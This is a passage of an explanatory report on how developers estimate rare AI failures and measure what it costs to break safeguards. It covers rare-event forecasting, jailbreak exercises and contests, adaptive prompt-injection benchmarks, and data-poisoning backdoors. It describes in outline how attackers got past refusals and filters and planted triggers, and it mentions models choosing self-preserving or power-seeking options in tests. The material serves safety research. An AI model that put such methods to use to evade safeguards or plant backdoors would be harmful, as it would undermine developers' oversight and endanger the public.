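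The classifier was also small, with 304 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). In a quick follow-up, Redwood found that it had barely learned from the attacks. It put the chance of an injury below 50% for over 99% of a held-out set of tool-assisted rewrites, although people had labelled most such rewrites injurious. A commenter reported that the much larger GPT-3 recognised the exploding eyes as an injury when asked to go through the passage step by step, but not when asked directly. Nate Thomas of Redwood replied that this was unsurprising, because the attack had targeted a different model, and that the useful question was how long an attack on GPT-3 itself would take.

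The project is therefore weak evidence about how robust today's models could be. It failed partly because a small classifier did not understand stories very well, whereas the catastrophes that most worried Redwood would require a highly competent model. The more durable result is the gap between the system's 0.003% failure rate and the 20 minutes a paid amateur needed to make it fail.

### Forecasting from a small test

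Redwood found two failures in 100,033 labelled snippets. Labelling samples this way is impractical for failures that occur once in a billion outputs. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) looked for information in the answers that did not fail. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, and they tested its Claude models.

Their method starts from a query's elicitation probability, p, the chance that a single answer to that query shows the unwanted behaviour. If a test takes one answer per query, a query with p of 1 in 10,000 and one with p of 1 in a trillion will almost certainly both pass. But the first is far more worrying, and a collection of such near misses can show what to expect from a much larger number of queries. The forecast takes four steps:

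1. Draw some queries, say 1,000, from the distribution expected in use, and measure p for each.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). The score rises with p and spreads out the tiny probabilities, which would otherwise all sit next to zero.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line. The score that one query in n exceeds is Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a, and the corresponding elicitation probability is exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

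The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies extreme events such as record floods. For a wide class of distributions, the distribution of the largest values approaches one of three standard shapes as the sample grows. In one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of S falls in a straight line for the largest values. Jones and colleagues had no proof that language models belong to this class. They guessed that they do by analogy with other regularities in how these models improve with scale, then checked whether the forecasts worked.

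In practice the line means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks −log p by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has a p above 1 in 100 million, and one in 1,000 has a p above 1 in 10,000. As powers of ten, these are 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁴, so the exponent has halved. A line through these two points has a = −3.32 and b = −14.28, and the exponent goes on halving:

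| Number of queries, n | Elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million (measured) |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 (forecast) |
| 1 million | About 1 in 3 (forecast) |

If the tester had sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 queries, they would almost certainly have seen no failures. But the forecast implies that a million similar queries would probably include one that produces a failure a third of the time.

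The developer may also want to know the chance of at least one failure when every user gets a single answer. This is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), and it can be high even if every p is small. With 100,000 queries that each have a p of 1 in 100,000, the chance is 63%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main test, Jones and colleagues used a version of Claude without the usual refusal training to write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these queries and compared them with the results in groups of 10,000 to 90,000. For the chance of at least one failure, they reused queries to simulate up to 500,000. They also compared their method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, where 1 means a factor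 of ten.

| Quantity forecast | Line through the top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability in the larger group | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, but a minority of very bad misses inflated it, and 72% of those forecasts came within a factor of ten. In forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% came within a factor of ten. The line was too low 34% of the time and the bell curve 72% of the time. A developer who relies on a forecast that is too low will underestimate the risk. The bell curve does badly because it predicts the most extreme query from the average one.

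These figures make the method look a little better than it is, because the team usually measured the probability of one exact sentence and ignored every other way of conveying the same information. This saved computing, since the model's token probabilities give that probability directly. In a smaller, more realistic check on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled full answers and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. The average error for the worst query was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, and forecasts of whether any query would succeed more than half the time were right in 75% of cases.

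The method also worked when no one was trying to cause harm. The team generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that turn a general model into, say, a sales or medical assistant. They gave the model multiple-choice questions in which one option would increase its power, keep it from being switched off or copy it elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. For the questions that matter most, where no prompt in the small test had made the bad choice the more likely one, the average error was 0.14, not much better than the bell curve's 0.18. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may also differ from what it does when it has real tools.

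The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries. A developer who tests 1,000 queries and expects a billion needs to forecast across a millionfold increase. Jones and colleagues think their fitted line would hold that far, but nobody has checked. The line is fitted to only ten points, and a small error in its slope would produce a large error in the forecast over that range.

### AI models as red-teamers

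DeepMind's 2022 loop had already used one language model to attack another. Redwood tried to train a language model to attack its classifier and failed, but had more success using GPT-3 to paraphrase examples that people had supplied. Human labellers judged about one in five of the paraphrases that the classifier let through to be injurious. This produced failures in bulk, but people still had to check each result.

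Jones and colleagues studied how to choose which AI model to use for writing attacks on a limited budget. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote better attacks than the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the team assumed that each Sonnet query cost 10 to 100 times as much. They took up to 1,000 queries from each model, forecast how the best query would improve with more attempts, and spent the remaining budget on the model with the better forecast.

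Over 223 combinations of price and budget, the forecast picked the better attacker 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the two attackers' best results differed by more than a factor of 100, it was right 79% of the time. In one case it correctly favoured Haiku with ten times as many queries over Sonnet, although Sonnet's attacks were stronger and improved faster with extra attempts. A weak attacker with many attempts can therefore beat a strong one with few, so restricting access to the best models may not keep attackers out.

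The gain from 54% to 63% is modest, and these AI red-teamers were simple. Each wrote its queries independently, without seeing the answers to earlier ones. A human red team, or an AI agent that adjusts its approach after each refusal, would probably find more, but the forecasting method would no longer work because later queries would come from a different distribution than early ones.

### Estimating rare events from unusual inputs

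Importance sampling measures rare events directly, whereas forecasts extrapolate from trends. Researchers who apply it to language models have to account for both unusual inputs and unlucky random draws when the model samples its output, but they have mostly studied the two separately.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used models that always chose the most probable next token, so each input had exactly one outcome. They estimated how often a random input of some kind, such as English or Spanish text, would make the model choose a particular token. Some of their methods searched for inputs that had this effect and reweighted them to correct for the search. Another method used the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. It split each recorded set of activations into two parts and recombined parts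 from different sets, so 1,000 recorded sets yielded a million artificial ones. In their tests on very small models, the input searches had lower average errors.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that each approach errs differently when the true probability is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. The input searches often found nothing and returned an estimate of zero. The recombination method tended to overestimate, because it treats the two parts as independent when they are not. Wu and Hilton had adjusted their estimates to avoid the zeros, but fitting the adjustment required the true probabilities, which a developer would not have.

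Parulekar and Liu's own method resembles subset simulation but works on the model's activations. It was usually more accurate than the recombination method, which tends to overestimate. A developer who is most worried about underestimates might still prefer the recombination method, because the worst error for a catastrophic failure is an estimate of zero.

### Altering a copy of the model

To measure rare answers that come from unlucky sampling, researchers keep the prompt fixed and alter a copy of the model so that it often gives the rare answer. They sample from the copy and weight each answer y by p(y)/q(y), where p(y) is the original model's probability of producing that exact text and q(y) is the copy's. Both are easy to compute by multiplying each model's probabilities for the tokens in y.

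Angell and colleagues made their copies by steering. They calculated the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless examples, then added it to the copy's activations while the copy wrote its answer. With 500 samples they could estimate a harm probability of about 1 in 10,000, and overall they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing. But steering requires examples of the bad behaviour, which don't exist for a sufficiently rare event.

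*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) avoided this requirement by retraining the copy. This is difficult because a rare event can usually happen in many ways, and the copy has to make all of them more common by about the same factor. Suppose a model produces a forbidden sentence once in a million answers, 60% of the time in wording X and 40% in wording Y. A good copy might produce X in 30% of its answers and Y in 20%. Every hit then has a weight of 2 in a million. A hundred samples contain about 50 hits, which gives the correct estimate of 1 in a million.

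Now suppose the retraining has found only X, so the copy produces X in half its answers and Y once in 10 million. A hundred samples again contain about 50 hits, but the estimate is 0.6 in a million because Y is missing. In the rare case that Y does appear, it carries a weight of 4 and raises the estimate to 4%, about 40,000 times too high. The estimate is unbiased, as it was with the humanoid posture that the failure predictor overlooked, but a developer who runs the method once will probably get a figure that is too low.

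To prevent this, Yang and colleagues trained the copy to maximise

guide − λ × drift

The guide is a score that rises as an answer comes closer to producing the event, even if the event does not happen. If the event is a certain word appearing, the guide is that word's log probability averaged over every position in the answer. Drift measures how far the copy's token probabilities have moved from the original model's. During training, the program raises λ when the weights become very unequal, a sign that the copy has fixed on a few wordings, and lowers λ when the weights are even.

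### Tests down to one in a billion

Yang and colleagues tested the method on 319 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion, using GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and a version of Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). Most of the events were the appearance of a particular word in the next 10, 30 or 50 tokens. These events have no safety significance, but the researchers could measure their true probabilities without seeing them happen. At each step of an ordinary answer, the model computes the probability that the chosen word comes next. Adding up these probabilities until the word appears or the answer ends, then averaging the totals over many answers, gives the word's true rate.

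The table shows how many answers from GPT-2 Small each approach needed to get within a factor of ten of the truth 95% of the time.

| Event | True probability | Ordinary sampling | Altered copy | Saving, including the cost of training the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word within 50 tokens | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 92 million | 1,100 | 950-fold |
| One word within 10 tokens | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 87 million | 350 | 1,750-fold |
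| Three words in a set order within 10 tokens | 1 in 800,000 | 2.4 million | 1,150 | 35-fold |
| Three words in any order within 10 tokens | 1 in 270,000 | 800,000 | 4,100 | 11-fold |

For single words in this probability range, the saving stayed above 800-fold even when the researchers required greater accuracy. The savings for three-word events look disappointing, partly because those events were far more common and so left less to save. For an event that happens about once in 400 answers, training the copy took roughly 60 times as much work as simply sampling. But the any-order events needed more samples than the fixed-order ones despite being more common, so the number of ways an event can happen seems to matter as well as its rarity, and real failures can happen in a great many ways.

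The remaining error is large by most standards. With 128 samples from the trained copy, 95% of the estimates for GPT-2's rarest words fell within 1.2 orders of magnitude of the true rate, a factor of about 15. A true rate of 1 in a billion might be estimated as 1 in 67 million or 1 in 15 billion. This could be good enough for a decision about release, since otherwise we would know only that the rate lies between zero and the limit set by the rule of three. But the errors were larger on Gemma-2, the bigger of the two models, and Gemma-2 is far smaller than the models that companies sell.

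### Harmful events and verifiable ones

Nobody has yet checked such a method on failures that are both harmful and extremely rare. Measuring a one-in-a-billion event to within 10% by ordinary sampling would take about 100 billion answers, so researchers have to choose between testing realistic failures and testing outputs whose true rate they know. Yang and colleagues chose words whose true rate they could calculate. Angell and colleagues chose harmful answers, but had only 10,000 ordinary samples per request to compare with, so they could not check any estimate much below 1 in 10,000. False alarms by their AI judge also matter most at such low rates.

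The methods also require someone to name the event in advance. Jones and colleagues listed their dangerous topics, and Yang and colleagues needed a guide for each event. Yang and colleagues suggest that the guide can be rough. For an AI agent that obtains extra permissions and then deletes important data, the guide could reward any attempt to issue the delete command, and a separate check could discard the attempts that lacked permission. This would miss an agent that destroyed the same data by overwriting it, and the omission would not show in the weights, because the copy would never have tried overwriting the data.

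Once testers have specified the event, though, the altered copy can show how it might happen. In Yang and colleagues' study, the copies wrote mostly natural sentences that met the condition, and the original model could have written any of them. A red team could use such sentences as leads.

### From ordinary users to an adversary

Jones and colleagues assumed that future queries would come from the same distribution as the test queries, but acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt. Angell and colleagues tested the effect of wording alone. They had another AI model rewrite each of 309 harmful requests 25 times, without instructing it to defeat any safeguard, and estimated the chance of a harmful answer to each version.

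The rewrites often changed that chance by several orders of magnitude. For one request for help with demeaning people, the model Phi-4 had an estimated 5-in-a-trillion chance of complying with the original wording and a 1.5-in-1,000 chance with the most effective rewrite. An attacker would therefore need about 200 billion attempts on average with the original wording, but only about 670 with the rewrite. The smaller probability is too small to confirm by ordinary sampling, but the researchers did confirm that the riskiest rewrites produced harmful answers sooner.

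A developer can partly allow for this by sampling rewrites as well. Let F be the share of test queries whose chance of harm is below some danger level. The chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds that level is then 1 − Fⁿ, so if 99.9% of queries are below it, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 new queries exceeds it. Angell and colleagues used 30% of their rewrites to accurately predict the worst cases among the rest. But the same AI model wrote all of these rewrites, and the formula would fail for an attacker who learns from each refusal and writes something unlike any of the rewrites.

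An estimate for one prompt does apply to an attacker who repeats that prompt. If the chance of a harmful answer is 1 in 10,000, the attacker needs about 10,000 tries, and a company that notices repeated requests can make this difficult. The company loses that control once the model's weights are public. Anyone who downloads the model can build the same unsafe copy that Angell and colleagues used for measurement, and then no longer needs thousands of tries on the original.

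## Expert exercises and contests: what it costs to break a safeguard

A skilled attacker would change the prompt after the first few refusals, so a fixed probability describes such an attack badly. Researchers who study skilled attackers therefore often measure the hours, money or attempts it takes to break the safeguards instead. Planners can use this figure fairly directly to help estimate the cost in Bier's inequality.

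Most of these exercises test safeguards meant to stop AI systems from helping with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, explosives and cyberattacks. The testers usually look for a universal jailbreak, one that works across many questions, because anyone attempting such a project would have many to ask.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tests the leading models, often together with the companies that make them. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Xander Davies, who leads its red team, compared two models released six months apart. The team took about ten minutes to jailbreak the first and more than seven hours to jailbreak the second. It had found a jailbreak for every model it had tried.

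The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the difference at 40-fold, but only for certain kinds of malicious request. The team needed about five hours to get one model to help with biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests, because the developer had put most of its safeguard work into biology. Breaking the latest models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to five hours. Davies had seen much less progress with models whose weights attackers can download.

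These gains came mostly from money and engineering, such as adding separate classifiers that check conversations for signs of harm. In a contest that the institute ran with the security company Gray Swan, models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well they resisted attack. A developer therefore can't expect safeguards to improve much just because its next model is more capable.

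Davies called time "a pretty rough metric". The ten minutes exclude the time spent inventing the attack, because the team used a public one it already knew. Part of the 40-fold rise therefore comes from having to invent an attack instead of looking one up. But the team's methods also kept improving, so an hour of its work probably tested a safeguard harder in late 2025 than a year earlier. The hours needed also depend on the team's size and computing power.

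An attacker who spends seven hours finding a way past a safeguard can reuse that method until the developer notices and fixes the weakness. If the attacker asks a thousand questions before then, the seven hours average out to about 25 seconds per question.

The institute's figures for 2026 are sparser. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. The previous year's figure was seven hours, but for a different model and possibly a different kind of request, so the similar times do not show that safeguards have stopped improving. The testers also had better tools, including an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, which the AI Security Institute had published in February 2026.

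### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

Adam Gleave and Kellin Pelrine, who had helped beat KataGo, later worked on a comparison of language models at FAR.AI, a non-profit that Gleave heads. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran the same attacks on the flagship models of four companies and estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for each.

The team began with 67 building blocks, most of them adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Some disguise a request, some give it a misleading context, and some follow up on the model's first reply. More than 100 million combinations are possible. The team tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that one experienced red-teamer had put together by hand.

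The target was a list of 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical requests that outside specialists had reviewed, and half were plainer requests with obvious harmful intent. Running everything against everything would have cost too much, so the researchers screened the combinations in three stages:

1. Try each combination on eight requests per area, and keep it for that model and area if it works on at least four.
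2. Try the survivors on 24 other requests, and keep those that work on at least half.
3. Try the remaining ones on all 72. A combination that works on at least 75% counts as a universal jailbreak for that model in that area.

The first screen loses very little. A combination that works on 75% of requests would fail it only about 3% of the time.

| Model, July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among the expert's 500 | Average cost of finding one at random | Cost per area for an attacker who stops at the first, leaving out biology |
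|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found | More than $14,200 |

Expertise helped greatly where a model had weaknesses to find. On Grok, about 6% of the random combinations worked in at least one area, compared with 77% of the expert's. On Gemini, the shares were 2% and 46%. The expert did not tailor the combinations to any model, and the gains were mostly against weaknesses that random search had already exposed. Someone with the expert's list would on average need only one or two attempts to find a universal jailbreak for Grok, and two or three for Gemini.

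The differences between companies also limit what one careful company can achieve, because an attacker who gives up on Claude can ask Grok, as in Bier's example of the 99-storey buildings.

### How firm the prices are

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) put the cost of breaking safeguards at under $300 for the two weaker models and above $14,000 for the two stronger ones, a gap of over a hundredfold. However, the figures come from two different calculations.

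The $58 and $278 are averages, equal to what the team spent on a model divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. A real attacker needs only one jailbreak, so the second calculation estimates the cost for an attacker who tries combinations in random order, screens each one cheaply, confirms the promising ones on about 100 requests and stops at the first success. It also corrects for near-duplicates, because ten versions of one trick are harder to find by chance than ten separate tricks. By this method, jailbreaking Gemini costs more than $300 in every area.

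The $14,200 comes only from the second calculation. If we compare like with like, the gap is still at least 69-fold to 139-fold for Grok, depending on the area, and at least 24-fold to 46-fold for Gemini. When Timm and colleagues varied their assumptions, the dollar figures changed a lot (Gemini's typical price ranged from $285 to $3,300), but the models' ranking stayed the same.

The $14,200 figure comes from the rule of three, which puts an upper limit on the share of combinations that could work and therefore a lower limit on the average cost of finding one. Trying ten times as many combinations without success would have raised that lower limit about tenfold. The figure is the same wherever random search found nothing, including for Grok and Gemini in biology, so it cannot be used to rank models that share it. Because the limit applies to the average cost, a lucky attacker could pay much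 less.

All these prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, and they exclude the attacker's own time. They are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what an attacker would pay.

The scoring is also uncertain. Three automated judges had to agree that an answer was compliant, relevant and detailed enough. When members of the red team labelled 600 answers by hand, they found that the automated scoring counted only 2.3% of harmless answers as successes but missed 23.6% of the real successes. If the judges miss successes at random, a jailbreak that works on 95% of requests would score about 73%, below the 75% needed to pass.

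In biology the judges missed a third, so even a perfect jailbreak would score about 67%. The misses can't be entirely random, since the expert's combinations produced ten universal biology jailbreaks for the earlier Grok 4.3. The judges probably recognise the fullest answers more reliably. Even so, the absence of biology jailbreaks in the random search is weaker evidence than the absence of cyber jailbreaks, because the judges missed only 11% in cyber.

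There is less reason to think that the judges missed successes against Claude and GPT. The team also labelled 100 random answers from each of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no real successes after a second review. By the rule of three, up to 3% of the attempts on each could still have succeeded.

Timm and colleagues did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate. Earlier research found that jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse, but the team cites newer work in which this effect disappears as models become more capable.

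### Why known attacks give only a lower bound

FAR.AI fixed all its attacks in advance, and apart from scripted follow-up questions, none changed in response to the model's answers. The team left out adaptive attacks, which repeatedly query the target and adjust to the result, because running such a search for every combination and request would have cost too much. According to the podcast page for The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Gleave said explicitly that this was deliberately not the hardest possible test.

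A developer can prepare for known techniques, but a model that resists them may still be vulnerable to new ones, as KataGo was after its developers had trained it against the first cyclic attack. A model that fails FAR.AI's test can be broken with few resources, but passing rules out only one way of doing that.

FAR.AI, Gleave's organisation, found no universal jailbreak for two models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. On August 3, five days after FAR.AI announced its results, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that a universal jailbreak had elicited help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol.

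According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*, the US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5 in June because of a cybersecurity jailbreak and lifted the restrictions on June 30, after Anthropic had dealt with the problem. FAR.AI tested the model about two weeks later, so the clean result applies to a safeguard that Anthropic had just repaired under considerable pressure.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending and programmes for Congress, ran covert tests in the spring of 2026. Its staff posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and tried to get plans for an attack. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that all four produced one in less than 12 hours. Two plans used explosives to cause mass casualties and two targeted the electrical grid. The safeguards refused requests, deleted answers and suspended accounts, but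 the testers got around them with common techniques. The testers then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and judged them feasible.

This is consistent with FAR.AI's results, because GAO's task was easier. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude or GPT, including the versions it tested in late June, but it required a method that worked on three quarters of the requests in an area. GAO needed only one workable plan from each system. GAO's testers could also change course after a refusal, and the attacks on the grid fall partly outside FAR.AI's five areas. Many real attackers would be content with GAO's result. The information was not new, but the systems assembled it in hours rather than the weeks or months GAO would have expected.

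### Fifteen rounds instead of one

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li measured more directly how much an attacker gains by adapting. Their benchmark, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, has 21 scenarios in which one language model tries to manipulate an agent built on another, including by prompt injection. The attacker has up to 15 rounds and can change its approach after seeing each reply.

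The attacks succeeded 0 to 1% of the time in the first round and 8.3 to 19.0% of the time over all 15 rounds, depending on the defender. A one-round test would have made these agents look almost invulnerable.

Some of that rise would come from having 15 chances instead of one. With a 1% chance in each round and no learning, the chance of at least one success would still be 14%, so the figures alone don't show how much of the rise is due to learning and how much to persistence. If the first-round rate were closer to zero, learning would account for more of the rise. The distinction hardly matters to a defender, because a real attacker can both learn and keep trying.

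The setup favoured the attacker because the defending agent had no memory and treated each message as a fresh conversation, whereas a company can notice repeated attempts and close the account. But it also favoured the defender by using only one attacking model at a time. Pooling the results of three attacking models produced up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best attacker had found alone. Most of these attacks bore little resemblance to those in existing benchmarks.

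Nasr and colleagues (2025) tested published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, and most failed once the attackers adapted to them.

### Bounties and contests

A company's own testers may share its blind spots, so some developers pay outsiders to look for jailbreaks. OpenAI and Anthropic both run such bounties for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. In principle, a bounty gives evidence of how much effort a jailbreak takes. If hundreds of skilled people tried for two months and nobody claimed the prize, the safeguard is probably quite good.

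The rules make this hard to judge from outside. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, researchers must apply and be accepted, sign a non-disclosure agreement, and submit any findings to the developer, which grades them against criteria the researchers cannot see. OpenAI's non-disclosure terms cover "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Anthropic's forbid participants from disclosing even jailbreaks it has already fixed without its consent. To interpret an unclaimed prize, we would want to know how many people tried, for how long, and how close they came, but the people who know are not free to tell us.

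The rules also affect who takes part. When OpenAI announced a biology bounty for GPT-5.5, many commenters on Hacker News objected to the agreement entrants had to sign. One wrote that the subject was their area but that signing was "a lot to ask". If the best attackers stay away, a bounty can end without a winner even though the safeguard could be broken. A developer that grades attacks on its own model also has a reason to mark them down, since companies like to report that their models withstood outside testing.

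Barton-Cooper and Gleave are not neutral. Both work in this field, and in October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI (now SpaceXAI), the maker of Grok, and received only an automated reply. But they quote the companies' own terms. They also cite Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 as an example of better practice. It is open to anyone, requires no non-disclosure agreement and allows publication after coordination with the company, although it pays nothing.

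Public contests produce far more attempts. Gray Swan has held 19 of them and says it has records of 8.5 million red-teaming conversations. Jain and colleagues released data from 18,422 attacker-defender battles in the final rounds of another open competition. Organisers can reuse successful attacks to test later models, as Gray Swan does.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* scores 54 models on the chance that a single attempt breaks their safeguards. In November 2026, that chance for requests about chemical weapons was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 50 attempts on the first model and 12 on the second.

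Independence is doubtful here, because the 1.4% could come from a few attacks that nearly always work, as with model A in the previous section, rather than from every attack having a small chance of success, as with model B. Getting past a safeguard for one answer is also much less than finding a universal jailbreak, so these percentages and FAR.AI's prices can't be converted into each other.

### Comparing results

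Chouldechova and colleagues warned that attack success rates often measure different things, as they do in the exercises above. GAO counted one feasible plan as a break, Gray Swan counted a single harmful answer, and FAR.AI required success on 75% of requests. A jailbreak that worked on 60% of FAR.AI's requests would count as a failure, though that rate would satisfy many attackers.

FAR.AI dealt with this problem by holding the attacks, requests and scoring constant. That makes its ranking of the four models fairly trustworthy and allows comparisons over time. For example, Grok 4.5 had none of the ten biology jailbreaks that the expert's combinations had found in Grok 4.3, but in each of the other four areas it had about as many jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 or more. An adaptive attacker treats every model differently, so an adaptive test is more realistic for each model but makes comparisons between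 models less certain.

Even giving every model the same test may not produce a meaningful ranking. Jain and colleagues used the same scenarios, attackers and scoring for three defending models. Attacks succeeded in 8.3% of runs against Claude Opus 4.6 and 11.1% against GPT-5.4, rates the researchers treat as equivalent. But in one scenario, attacks succeeded in 9 of 15 runs against Claude (60%) and 1 of 15 against GPT-5.4 (7%). With so few runs, the percentages are imprecise, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

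Across all 21 scenarios, the rankings agreed only weakly, scoring 0.21 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). The two models would look equally safe to a buyer who saw only the averages, but an attacker who tried every scenario would find that one model has a failure regime and exploit it.

Results also depend on who does the testing. FAR.AI's expert pool reflects one person's judgement, and another expert might have found a weakness in Claude or GPT, or far fewer in Gemini. GAO notes that the time its tests took could vary with the topic and the user's experience. Running Kaur's positive control first would help readers judge how much weight to give a red team's later failure to break a safeguard.

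### What a tester's failure says about a hostile state

We learn much less about what a hostile state could do when paid testers or volunteers fail to break a model than when they succeed. A well-funded intelligence service can surely do whatever GAO's staff can do in 12 hours, but it can also keep trying after the testers have stopped.

An invented example shows how much persistence alone can matter. Suppose a team has a 10% chance each week of finding a universal jailbreak. An eight-week bounty would end without a winner 43% of the time, and the developer might well announce that result as a success. An equally skilled state team working for a year would have a 99.6% chance of finding a jailbreak. These figures assume that each week is independent and that the safeguard stays the same. A developer that keeps improving its safeguards could lower the state's chances considerably.

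A state can also keep a jailbreak secret until it wants to use it, whereas testers report what they find and the developer repairs it. It can employ several teams with different habits, which should help for the same reason that pooling three attacking models helped Jain and colleagues. It may also be able to buy jailbreaks it can't find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that Anthropic has warned that researchers without a well-paid legitimate channel might sell theirs. An expense like FAR.AI's $14,200 might deter a lone amateur, but it would be trivial for a government.

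By Kaur's likelihood ratio, a clean result is also weak evidence if models that a state could break often achieve it. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted all 1,500 of FAR.AI's fixed attacks, but a report that somebody had broken it by other means appeared within days. Davies said that the field was "a long way from cracking it" against dedicated adversaries.

Safeguards that can be broken are still useful, because each increase in the effort required removes some potential attackers, probably including most of those who act alone. Far more people could follow a public recipe than could run a seven-hour attack with specialised tools, and far fewer still could sustain a campaign for a year. Safeguards on dangerous knowledge matter least against states, many of which already employ chemists and weapons engineers and have little need of a chatbot's advice.

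A state that wants to disrupt an AI system poses a different problem, which most of these exercises did not test. FAR.AI examined chat answers and gave the models no tools or tasks to carry out. GAO asked for plans. To sabotage a company's AI agents, an attacker would have to make them act wrongly while they work. The nearest measurement here is the 8 to 19% reported by Jain and colleagues, whose attackers had only 15 rounds to try.

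## Poisoning experiments: failures planted during training

An adversary who can influence a system's training can create a failure instead of searching for an existing one. The usual method is data poisoning, which means adding training examples that teach the model a hidden rule. The result is a backdoor, a failure that appears only when a trigger chosen by the attacker is present.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a small example in which a model learns to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. But in some training examples, a two-word phrase comes before the question, and the answer repeats the user's mistake. The trained model accepts nearly every wrong suggestion that follows the phrase. Without the phrase it gets about 88% of questions right, the same as a model with no backdoor.

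### Why random tests miss the trigger

The model in most of Khilar's experiments has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. For simplicity, this calculation treats each token as a word and assumes the trigger is k random words in a fixed order. The chance that k random words in a row match the trigger is then 1 in 49,152ᵏ. A prompt of 1,000 random words has about 1,000 places where the trigger could start, so the chance that it contains the trigger is about 1,000 in 49,152ᵏ.

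| Words in the trigger | Possible triggers | Average wait at a billion random prompts a day |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.4 billion | 3.5 minutes |
| 3 | 119 trillion | 4 months |
| 4 | 5.8 × 10¹⁸ | 16,000 years |
| 5 | 2.9 × 10²³ | 790 million years |

Real prompts are not random words, which usually helps the attacker, who can choose a trigger made of words that nobody would put together. The attacker needs only one prompt to set off the backdoor, but a backdoored model passes random tests about as often as a model without one. In Kaur's terms, the likelihood ratio of a clean run is therefore almost exactly 1.

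### How many poisoned documents are enough

Developers pretrain language models on huge amounts of text from the web, where anyone can publish. Earlier research assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of this text, such as 0.1%, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents an attack needs stays nearly constant as models grow. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. These documents taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Larger models trained on proportionally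 more clean text. The researchers then had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, and compared how random the outputs were.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and at none with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. Poisoning 0.1% of that text would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

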